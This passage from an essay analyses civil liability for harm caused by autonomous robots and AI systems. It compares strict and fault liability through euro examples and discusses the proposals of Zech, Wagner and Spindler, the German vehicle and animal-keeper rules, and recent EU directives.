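Suppose a firm can gain 100 euros by running a cleaning robot through a crowded station for an hour. Even with due care, there is a 1 per cent chance of an injury costing 12,000 euros, so the expected harm is 120 euros. Under fault liability the firm runs the robot because it keeps the 100 euros while passengers bear the expected harm, leaving a net expected loss of 20 euros. Under strict liability the firm would bear that loss itself, so it does not run the robot. At night, when the station is nearly empty and the expected harm is perhaps 30 euros, the firm runs it under either rule.

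Strict liability can also give firms a reason to make the robot safer. A better sensor might cost 10 euros an hour and reduce the expected harm in the crowded station from 120 to 80 euros. If courts do not yet regard the sensor as part of due care, a firm liable only for fault has no financial reason to buy it. A strictly liable firm does, because it comes out 10 euros ahead in the crowded hour after paying for the sensor and the expected harm. Zech considers this incentive especially valuable for technology that is still developing.

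In practice, nobody has such exact figures. Under fault liability, a judge must decide how much risk is acceptable, and usually knows less about the technology than the people who build and use it. The judge also knows that an accident has happened, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Strict liability leaves the estimate to those with better information. Zech takes this point partly from a 1999 article by Wagner.

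In their textbook on the economic analysis of civil law, Schäfer and Ott object that liability cannot influence people's behaviour if they could not have recognised the risk. Zech replies that people can at least recognise that a novel technology may bring unknown risks, and that such ignorance is a matter of degree. His reply is fair for a company that releases a learning robot but weaker for a family that buys one.

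One advantage of fault liability over strict liability is that it gives victims more reason to protect themselves, because they bear the loss when everyone else has been careful. Zech doubts that this works for new machines, whose dangers most people do not know. If delivery robots use every pavement, pedestrians can hardly avoid them.

A common worry is that strict liability would deter useful innovation. In the station example, if passengers value the cleaner floor at 30 euros but the firm cannot charge them for it, the crowded hour is worth 130 euros in total and causes 120 euros of expected harm. A strictly liable firm would still cancel it, because the firm receives only 100 euros of that value. Zech answers that strict liability leaves the decision to the user, whereas a regulator that knows too little about a risk might have to ban the technology. He recommends precise conditions and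 upper limits on damages, so that insurers can calculate the risk. But an upper limit makes victims bear part of the most severe losses, which weakens the incentive that justified the rule.

Strict liability also achieves little when a company has few assets. If the cleaning firm has only 5,000 euros, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost for the crowded hour falls from 120 to 50 euros. It would then run the robot, and an injured passenger would go largely uncompensated. Zech therefore wants to combine strict liability with compulsory insurance or some other financial security.

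### Manufacturer or operator?

In his chapter in Gless and Seelmann, Zech considers two forms of strict liability that a legislature could introduce once it permits autonomous robots outside protected spaces. One would fall on manufacturers and be modelled on section 37(2) of the Genetic Engineering Act (Gentechnikgesetz), which covers development risks, meaning dangers that nobody could have recognised when the product went on sale. Ordinary product liability is narrower because, although it requires no proof of fault, it applies only to defective products. Zech regards it as, in substance, liability for a breach of duty.

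Liability for development risks would put strong pressure on manufacturers to improve their robots. If another company developed the technology, the manufacturer could usually pass some of this pressure on to it through a licence agreement. But manufacturers might be unable to calculate the risk and might therefore keep useful robots off the market.

The other form falls on operators and follows the rule for motor vehicles. The law would permit the use of robots on certain conditions, make their operators strictly liable and require them to take out insurance. Zech saw a weakness here too, because operators cannot usually improve the technology, and robots were much less mature than cars. He expected buyers' demand for safe robots to partly offset this. Insurance need not make operators careless either, since insurers can charge more to those who cause accidents. On balance, Zech saw much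 merit in insured operator liability in 2016.

Zech justifies a vehicle-style rule on the ground that society wants people to use the technology despite its dangers. Strict liability with compulsory insurance spreads the resulting losses over all operators and guarantees compensation to victims. It can do this even if an individual operator cannot make the machine any safer, so his justification need not conflict with his objection to section 833, although a robot's user has no more influence over the autonomy risk under a vehicle-style rule.

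Operator liability can also affect how owners use a machine after they buy it. A strictly liable manufacturer would add the expected cost of accidents to the price, which would deter some buyers. But after the purchase, an owner who runs a mower every day while children are playing would pay no more than one who runs it once a week in an empty garden. The first owner has a reason to cut back only if the rule makes operators bear the cost of accidents or pay premiums that depend on use.

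### Why the vehicle rule attracts more support

Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG), the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for personal injury and property damage that its operation causes, except in cases of force majeure. As Christian Armbrüster explains in Gless and Seelmann, the operating risk that keepers bear includes both driving errors and technical defects. Someone hit by a partly automated car can therefore claim against the keeper without finding out whether the driver or the software made the mistake. The driver is also liable, but only for presumed fault.

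This claim is valuable to victims because insurance is compulsory. The insurance is mainly meant to protect victims, though it also saves keepers and drivers from financial ruin. The insurer must pay even if the driver was grossly negligent, but need not pay if the driver caused the harm intentionally. In that case, victims can turn to a compensation fund. The state working group on digital law whose earlier report Justiz NRW published also relied on this combination of liability and insurance for autonomous driving in a contribution to the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on road traffic law. It stressed that victims can claim directly from the insurer.

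Section 833 provides no such security, so a cyclist injured by a family's dog may win in court and still receive very little if the family has neither insurance nor savings. Section 7 also has no counterpart to the working-animal exception, so a taxi company is strictly liable, just as a private motorist is. Because the vehicle rule already covers technical failures, a legislature adapting it to robots would not have to decide what the "nature" of a machine is.

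However, the vehicle rule depends on institutions that do not exist for most robots. Cars need approval before they may use public roads, and victims can use the number plate to find the insurer. According to the working group's contribution, the legislature should use approval rules to limit the dangers of autonomous systems to a level society accepts, and design liability rules to fit. A household mower has no number plate, and a software agent may run on many servers at once. Extending the vehicle rule to such systems would require a way to decide which ones need insurance and who must buy it.

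Spindler, a professor of business and e-commerce law in Göttingen, defended the existing rule for cars in a lecture in Würzburg. The slides, *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge* (Spindler, 2016), describe software that its makers have not fully specified in advance. It can adapt to new surroundings and to a driver's preferences, but it cannot fundamentally reprogram itself. No software is perfect, and limited predictability makes this problem worse.

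Spindler argues for retaining strict keeper liability. The legislature introduced it because people were using a dangerous technology that they could not fully control. Victims can hardly protect themselves, whereas the keeper decides whether to use the vehicle. He rejects the objection that strict liability would hold back innovation, because cars came into mass use under the same rule. Caps on damages also help address this concern, and insurers that collect accident data can put pressure on manufacturers as well as keepers.

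Spindler argues that a driver who checks the system, installs updates and monitors it could often avoid liability for a surprising action by the software. Requiring the driver to be ready to intervene at every moment would defeat the purpose of autonomous driving. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, because hardware, software and human conduct interact and the manufacturer is not liable under the general law for dangers it could not have foreseen. Spindler does not want victims to have to work out how each of these contributed to the harm. Keeper liability spares them this task in most car accidents, while log files help the companies involved divide the costs among themselves.

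He defends section 7 but is more cautious about other technologies. He sees a need for reform in areas that strict liability does not already cover, because causation and fault are so hard to prove. Where a technology cannot be fully controlled, he suggests combining supervision, liability law and technical standards. He does not propose strict liability for every operator in the slides. He also does not mention section 833 there or compare car owners with dog owners, though his reasoning about the keeper's decision would fit both.

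Spindler returned to the subject in a 2019 chapter on user liability and strict liability for robots. Zech lists the chapter among the proposals for strict liability of manufacturers and cites its warning that connected systems can create the wrong incentives. Spindler's wish to keep strict liability for vehicles is therefore not good evidence that he supported the animal model.

Even traffic lawyers who support the vehicle rule do not necessarily regard it as permanent. A January 2023 paper from the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag predicts that product defects will cause a larger share of accidents as driving becomes automated. It says the legislature could consider moving to manufacturer liability if autonomous vehicles have so few accidents that their danger no longer justifies keeper liability. It also says victims must not find it harder to obtain compensation than they do from the keeper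 today.

### Wagner's alternative and Zech's later plan

Wagner favours stricter liability for manufacturers and opposes strict liability for users. He thinks the manufacturer determines how an autonomous system behaves, while a user who buys a finished machine has less and less control over it. His position fits the economic argument about information, because a company that designs and updates thousands of identical robots learns far more from their accidents than any single owner could.

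Wagner differs from Zech's 2016 position mainly on how to compensate victims. Zech accepts that manufacturers control the autonomy risk but sees advantages in making operators pay through insurance. Wagner would hold manufacturers liable because they have that control. His solution is attractive for a family's robotic mower but less convincing for a warehouse operator that trains its own robots and decides how fast they drive past people, unless the law treats that operator as a manufacturer.

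By 2020, Zech had set out his proposals in stages. In the short term, courts could adapt duties of care and the burden of proof, and product liability would play a large part. In the medium term, the legislature should consider strict liability for certain digital systems, provided it defines them clearly. In the long term, if people can no longer avoid digital systems in daily life, Germany might need public accident insurance for harm caused by AI.

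Such insurance would work like the existing scheme for workplace accidents. An injured person would have to show only that a covered type of system was an essential cause of the harm, without identifying a particular wrongdoer. This would help if several connected cars and a data platform each contributed to a collision and nobody could reconstruct whose data were wrong. Manufacturers and professional operators would pay contributions, with surcharges for those that behaved badly, and the insurer could recover its costs from a careless company.

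In 2016 Zech considered this solution inferior to strict liability because it might weaken the incentives for safety. He later gave more weight to surcharges and recovery claims, and to cases in which strict liability fails because the victim cannot prove who caused the harm. The scheme would still need to define which systems it covers. Otherwise its contributors could have to pay for every accident that involved a computer, however remotely.

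The 73rd German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag) took place in Bonn in September 2022 (Betriebs-Berater, *djt*, 2022). Its civil law division, chaired by Wagner, debated whether and how liability law should develop in response to autonomous digital systems. Zech wrote the conference's expert opinion on these systems.

### What EU lawmakers proposed

The European Parliament came closer than any other EU institution to creating strict liability for operators. Its rapporteur, the German politician Axel Voss, summarised his draft in a May 2020 factsheet, *Haftung des Betreibers* (Voss, 2020). Under the draft, the operator of a "high-risk" AI system would be strictly liable, with force majeure as the only defence, and would have to insure every such system. Other operators would be liable for presumed fault unless they proved that they had taken due care or that someone had activated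 the system without their knowledge. They would still have to pay for damage caused by a hacker who could not be traced or had no money.

The European Parliament adopted its proposal on 20 October 2020. Like section 833, it combines strict liability with presumed fault, but which rule applies depends on how dangerous the system is rather than the purpose for which someone keeps it. A household and a landscaping firm with the same mower would face the same rule. If the mower did not count as high-risk, both could avoid liability by proving due care, and a child injured by it might receive nothing from either. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation*, also notes that the draft did not fully settle manufacturers' responsibility.

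The resolution was only a recommendation to the European Commission, which alone could formally propose such a law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. Neither proposal included new strict liability rules for operators.

*Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a report by the German states' working group „Digitaler Neustart“, concluded that the proposals gave no reason to depart from the principles of German liability law. Regardless of what the EU did, it found no need for strict liability that would apply to manufacturers or operators without fault or a defect. The state justice ministers endorsed this at their conference, the Justizministerkonferenz, and welcomed the Commission's decision not to introduce such liability.

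The proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of an operator's liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a breach of duty and what the system did. The European Commission argued that AI cases might take much longer than others, which could discourage victims from suing. It also feared that national courts would adapt old rules case by case, leaving companies unsure of their liability. The member states and Parliament did not agree on the proposal, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, which it later did.

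The product liability proposal, which Wagner (2023) discussed in detail, became Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain subject to the previous rules, so those rules would cover a mower sold in 2025 even if it injured someone in 2027.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control or by the lack of updates needed for safety. Courts can order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely, but the manufacturer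 can rebut the presumption.

The directive still does not impose the liability for development risks that Zech took from genetic engineering law. Liability requires a defect, and under the directive's general rule a manufacturer can escape it by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology. In December 2025, the German federal cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act to implement the directive. Like the directive, the bill places liability on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not on people who merely use a product.

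### What remains uncovered for operators

Operators are still mainly liable under section 823 BGB, unless a special rule such as section 7 StVG applies. If the robot mower had turned towards the child because its owner had ignored a safety update, the owner could be liable. If the owner had done everything right, the child would have to claim against the manufacturer. The new rules strengthen that claim considerably, since a mower that drives at a child after stopping for people many times is likely to count as defective. But if the court finds no defect, or the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, neither the manufacturer nor the careful owner has to pay, whereas a keeper whose dog bit the child would have to.

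Liability can also depend on how the damaged property is used. In Janal's example of the irrigation controller that floods the neighbour's land, the directive can cover damage to a home but not to a building used exclusively for business. The January 2023 paper from the Verkehrsgerichtstag had recommended including property in professional use. Section 833 does not distinguish between private and business property, so the keeper of a bull that breaks through a wall owes compensation whether the building is a home or a workshop.

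Under the directive, anyone, including an operator, who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer. This could cover a company that retrains a warehouse robot so extensively that its risks change. A company that does not change the software but sends the robot through a crowded hall remains an ordinary operator, and an injured visitor must prove that the company was careless to get compensation from it.
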